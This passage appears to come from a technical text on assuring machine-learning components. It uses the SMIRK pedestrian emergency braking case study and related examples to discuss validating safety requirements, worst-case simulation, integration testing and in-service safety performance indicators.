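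A procedure or display also has to address the particular hazard. The sepsis safety case counts interpretability as a barrier against sudden dose changes, based on a ranking of the features that most influence the model. That ranking explains only whether the model recommends a vasopressor, since the researchers deliberately left out the size of the dose. It may help a doctor judge whether the model's reasoning is medically sensible, but it gives little help in spotting a sudden change in dose.

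A better display can't make up for an alert that arrives too late. The model also determines how often a safeguard interrupts people. With the original sepsis model, a confirmation prompt for sudden changes would have appeared at least once for 35% of patients, and doctors might soon have clicked through it without reading. With the modified model, it would have appeared for 8%. The model therefore needs a separate requirement that limits the number of sudden changes per shift. The hospital could set that limit by testing how many prompts doctors still read.

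## Validating the requirements and revising them in service

Even thorough verification shows only that a model meets its requirements, which may be wrong. Validation checks whether a component that meets them would keep the whole system safe. In the stop-sign example, only validation can reveal that the distance d is too short.

Hawkins and colleagues name two common ways to validate ML safety requirements. In a review, domain experts read all the documentation and judge whether the requirements will deliver the intended safe operation. In a simulation, engineers model a system whose ML component meets the requirements and observe what happens in a set of operational scenarios. Paterson and colleagues describe the same two methods in their restatement of AMLAS. Neither publication explains how poorly the simulated component should perform while still meeting the requirements, although the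 value of the simulation depends on this. Engineers could try both methods on the requirements in the published safety case for SMIRK, a braking system.

### SMIRK and its test results

SMIRK is open-source software for pedestrian emergency braking that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present its safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which they believe is the first complete use of AMLAS by people who did not create the method. They limited the ODD to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

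When the radar reports an object that the car would hit in less than 4 seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The car brakes fully if the object passes this check and satisfies a few plausibility rules.

The team identified two hazards, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that isn't a pedestrian, and derived six performance requirements from them. The table compares the requirements with the results on the verification data. These data are simulated images of a woman, a child and a construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data.

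| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | – | Largest error 12.8 cm |
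| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second | – | Slowest image took 52 milliseconds |

The network alone exceeded the limit on false detections, so the safety case depends on the anomaly detector. With the detector, 2.3% of the five-image sequences contain two or more misses, but the requirement allows only 1%. Borg and colleagues still count the requirement as met because their results tables use a limit of 3%, and they don't explain the difference.

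The anomaly detector removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but added 2,762 misses. Of the added misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, whose clothing presumably looked too unlike that of the three people in the training data. In total, the worker accounts for about 2,600 of the 2,972 misses within 80 metres, and the child for 294. Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group, which is true only if one includes images from beyond 80 metres. Once SMIRK has rejected an object as an anomaly, it keeps rejecting it, so a single rejection could prevent the car from braking for a worker at all, although the car did brake in all four system tests that included him.

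These misses also cluster. If they were independent, the same number would have affected only about 0.4% of the five-image sequences.

Borg and colleagues conclude that even a very restricted ODD leads to a considerable safety case. Their project took two years and produced the 34 artefacts that AMLAS prescribes, along with 185 GB of images and related data. They spent substantial time agreeing on what the metrics meant, since a correctly detected pedestrian counts as a false positive if the bounding box fits badly. Their industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability. RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the code, limits the safety case to the challenges that machine learning introduces and assumes that the surrounding development complies with ISO 26262.

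### Validation by review

SMIRK's evidence for validation comes from a formal inspection. Each reviewer read the requirements specification alone, with a checklist and an assigned perspective. Two weeks later, they met and compared findings. The inspection led the team to add two robustness requirements. One requires the component to identify pedestrians regardless of their size, and the other regardless of their appearance.

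The team also used capture-recapture, a statistical method that estimates how many problems reviewers have not found. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's problems. If those 15 are also half of all the problems, there are about 30 in total, and the two reviewers have found 25 of them. The method assumes that reviewers search independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. The estimate leaves out any assumption that everybody in the field takes for granted, because no reviewer lists it.

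Reviewers can also accept a threshold that nobody has derived. SMIRK's 93% comes from an example in AMLAS, and most of the other limits come from earlier research systems. Borg and colleagues say they validated the 93% empirically, first in a feasibility analysis and then in system tests. The feasibility analysis can show that a model can reach 93%, and the system tests can show that the car works with the model they built. Neither shows that the car would be safe with a model that only just meets the limits.

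### Simulating the worst component that passes

To find out, engineers can replace the trained model in the simulator with a stand-in that performs only as well as the requirements demand:

1. Keep the rest of the system unchanged and give the stand-in the true positions of all objects.
2. Make it commit every error that the requirements permit, at the moments and in the directions that do the most harm.
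3. If the vehicle becomes unsafe, add or tighten a requirement and run the simulation again.

Unlike in error-injection studies, the requirements fix the number and size of the errors, and engineers vary only how they arrange them.

SMIRK's requirements show why the arrangement matters. At 70 km/h, a car is 78 metres from a stationary pedestrian 4 seconds before impact, and the camera records 40 images in that time. If the driver doesn't react and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the component identifies the pedestrian, it needs 27 metres to stop.

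| Images missed from the start of the approach | Distance left when braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 m | No impact |
| 26 | 27 m | No impact, with 20 cm to spare |
| 30 | 19 m | 37 km/h |
| 35 | 10 m | 56 km/h |
| 40 | 0 m | 70 km/h |

The requirements limit only averages over all images and sequences, but the risk of a collision also depends on how the misses are distributed. A stand-in that missed 7% of images at random would miss the first 27 with a probability of about 10⁻³¹, so no realistic number of simulations would produce a collision. A stand-in that misses every image on 1 approach in 100 and none on the others misses 1% of the images and fails on 1% of the five-image sequences. It meets every numerical limit in SMIRK's list, yet hits 1 pedestrian in 100 at full speed. Without the requirement on five-image sequences, a stand-in with this pattern of misses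 could hit 7 in 100. With the 3% limit from the results tables, it could hit 3 in 100.

The stand-in violates SMIRK's more general requirement to identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios". The team tested that requirement in 25 scenarios, and a component that fails on 1 approach in 100 would have a 78% chance of passing all 25.

The missing requirement is a limit on misses during each approach to a pedestrian. It might be that the component shall not miss a pedestrian in more than 10 successive images once the time to collision is below 4 seconds, with a maximum rate for exceeding that limit. After 10 missed images, the car has 58 metres left and can stop even if the road allows a deceleration of only 3.3 metres per second squared.

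A second run may reveal another gap. SMIRK can brake after a single detection, but some planners wait for five in a row. A stand-in that reported the pedestrian only in every eleventh image would meet the new limit, but such a planner would never brake. The engineers would then have to change the planner or require five detections in a row by a certain distance.

Like error injection, the method covers only the arrangements and scenarios that engineers try, though a search algorithm like the one by Sadeghi and colleagues can try more of them.

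### Integration tests and erroneous outputs

In Stage 6 of AMLAS, which covers deployment, developers install the model on its intended hardware, connect it to the rest of the system and test the whole against the system safety requirements in realistic scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues prefer tests on the actual system, or at least with its real hardware connected to a simulator, because simulators often represent sensor noise poorly. They also suggest shadow deployment, where the new system runs in its real environment while an established one stays in control. A hospital could similarly spend six months trying out a system that diagnoses retinal disease, with clinicians making every decision.

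The team ran SMIRK's integration tests in the simulator. The 25 pedestrian scenarios, drawn from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, together covered every pair of conditions. Another 13 scenarios contained geometric shapes such as cubes and cones. The team also repeated each scenario with random changes of up to 10%. The car never braked for a shape, but this is weak evidence about ghost braking for a deer or a roadside bin.

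The car began braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios but hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before hitting them. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting them. Both tests counted as passed because the test criterion, like SMIRK's system safety requirement, was only that the car start braking.

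The short distance alone does not easily explain the collision at 15.99 metres per second. The two were closing at about 19 metres per second, which left just over a second, enough for full braking to reduce the speed considerably. Borg and colleagues report no delay between the radar's warning and the start of braking, but they measured the delay from the moment the radar first reported a time to collision below 4 seconds. If the radar reported late, the measured delay would still be zero, and no requirement on the camera component would cover the late report.

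AMLAS also requires developers to predict the model's erroneous outputs, record them in an "erroneous behaviour log" and design the system to remain acceptably safe despite them. For example, people do not vanish, so a car can ignore a failure to detect a known pedestrian that lasts only a few images. During operation, the system must monitor the model's outputs and internal states for errors and check that the main assumptions about its environment still hold. If a pedestrian detector works only in daylight, the car can measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

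SMIRK's log lists children far away and pedestrians partly outside the camera's view. The component missed 22% of the partly visible pedestrians. The log also records that the anomaly detector was unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres. When the detector rejects an object, SMIRK doesn't brake and leaves control with the driver. This is sensible if the object is a cone, but if it is a construction worker, not braking creates the missed-pedestrian hazard.

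### Changing the design or the ODD

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developers would tell the vehicle team about the problem with construction workers and the conditions in which it occurs. The vehicle team can then handle it under ISO 21448, whose process Borg and colleagues summarise as a loop. Engineers analyse the risk, look for conditions that trigger it, test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high at any of these points, they modify the function, update the requirements and repeat the loop.

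The vehicle team might solve the problem without changing any requirement by adding more images of workers to the anomaly detector's training data. The software could instead let later images overrule a rejection, but it might then mistake more cones for people, so the team would have to test for ghost braking again. Excluding roadworks from the ODD would avoid changes to the detector, but the car would then have to recognise roadworks before it reached the first worker. Waymo's recall over construction zones suggests that this new perception requirement is difficult to meet.

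### Turning an assumption into an indicator

Some assumptions become false only after release, for example when a hedge grows over a sign. UL 4600 provides safety performance indicators (SPIs) to detect such changes. An SPI uses data from many drives to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds, whereas a run-time monitor such as the light sensor responds within a single drive.

To create an SPI, engineers choose a quantity that would change if the assumption became false, and set a threshold for it. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the assumption has lost its support, and the team must reopen every part of the safety case that relies on it, even if no accident is imminent. The following indicators, with illustrative thresholds, could be used for three assumptions behind the stop-sign distance d.

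| Assumption | Monitored quantity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The sign is visible from distance d | Distance at which the detector first reports each mapped sign | Less than d on more than 1 approach in 1,000 |
| The road allows deceleration a | Deceleration at which the wheels begin to slip | Below a on more than 1 stop in 10,000 |
| Braking starts within t of the first report | Time between the two events in the car's log | Longer than t on any stop |

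The last indicator would reveal on the first test drive that a planner waits for five successive images, even if nobody had documented that rule.

A limit on consecutive missed images takes longer to check. Suppose the car's object database drops a sign after one second without confirmation, which is 30 images at 30 frames a second. The safety case depends on the detector missing a sign for longer than that on at most 1 approach in 10,000. The team cannot find these gaps from the detector's output alone, because a missed sign leaves no record. They need a reference, such as a map of signs, but they will still not count a sign that is missing from the map and that the detector never reports.

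The team also has to distinguish a worse detector from bad luck. It could set the alarm threshold so that a detector that just meets the assumption triggers a false alarm in at most 5% of counts, while one that is worse by a given factor triggers an alarm in at least 90%. The team can then use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, to calculate how much driving it needs. The table assumes one stop sign per kilometre and 200 kilometres per car per day.

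| Actual rate of long gaps | Approaches needed | Number of gaps that raises the alarm | Time for one car | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 | 130,000 | 20 | 650 days | 6.5 days |
| 5 in 10,000 | 13,500 | 4 | 68 days | 0.7 days |
| 10 in 10,000 | 5,500 | 3 | 28 days | 0.3 days |

With a fleet of 100 cars, the team could therefore detect a doubling within a week, after about 26 long gaps. If the assumption were 1 in a million, this would take 650 days. The team could instead monitor a more frequent event, such as gaps of more than 10 images. If these were 50 times as common and doubled along with the long gaps, the team could detect the change in 13 days. However, a dirty lens that blocks the view for a whole approach might produce long gaps without increasing the number of short ones.

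The calculation also assumes that the gaps are independent. If a hedge covers one sign and every car passes it daily, all 20 gaps may come from a single junction. The count then gives little evidence about how the detector performs in general, but the team can find the junction from the recorded locations.

Once the alarm is confirmed, the team can retrain the detector, reduce the speed or make the database keep signs for two seconds instead of one. Keeping signs longer also keeps false detections longer, so the team would have to recheck the requirement that limits false detections.

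### Monitors and unwritten assumptions

SMIRK's anomaly detector is a published example of a kind of run-time assumption monitor that Hawkins and colleagues suggest. The team first gave it whole images. It showed promise at detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but hardly reacted to a cone or a cube because the background dominated the image. The final version examines only the area around the detected object. It rejected all the shapes in the tests, but presumably lost some of the earlier version's ability to detect when the car had left its ODD. The monitor also runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it can't detect one that the network has missed.

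Critics can object that engineers can monitor only assumptions somebody has written down. For example, engineers could not have monitored the heading assumption behind the Phoenix collisions until somebody noticed it.

The objection is weaker for indicators of outcomes, such as hard braking, the smallest distance to a pedestrian or the speed at impact, because they require no theory of what might go wrong. In SMIRK's tests, the speed at impact revealed a problem that the measured braking delay did not.

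Outcome indicators are slow when the outcome is rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet has fewer than one collision per million hours takes about 3 million collision-free hours. Near misses are more frequent, so they provide earlier warnings, but engineers still have to trace each one back through the system to find the assumption that failed. If nobody had recorded that assumption, the engineers can add it to the safety case with its own indicator. For SMIRK, such an assumption might be that the radar reports every object on the road within a tenth of a second of its coming into range.
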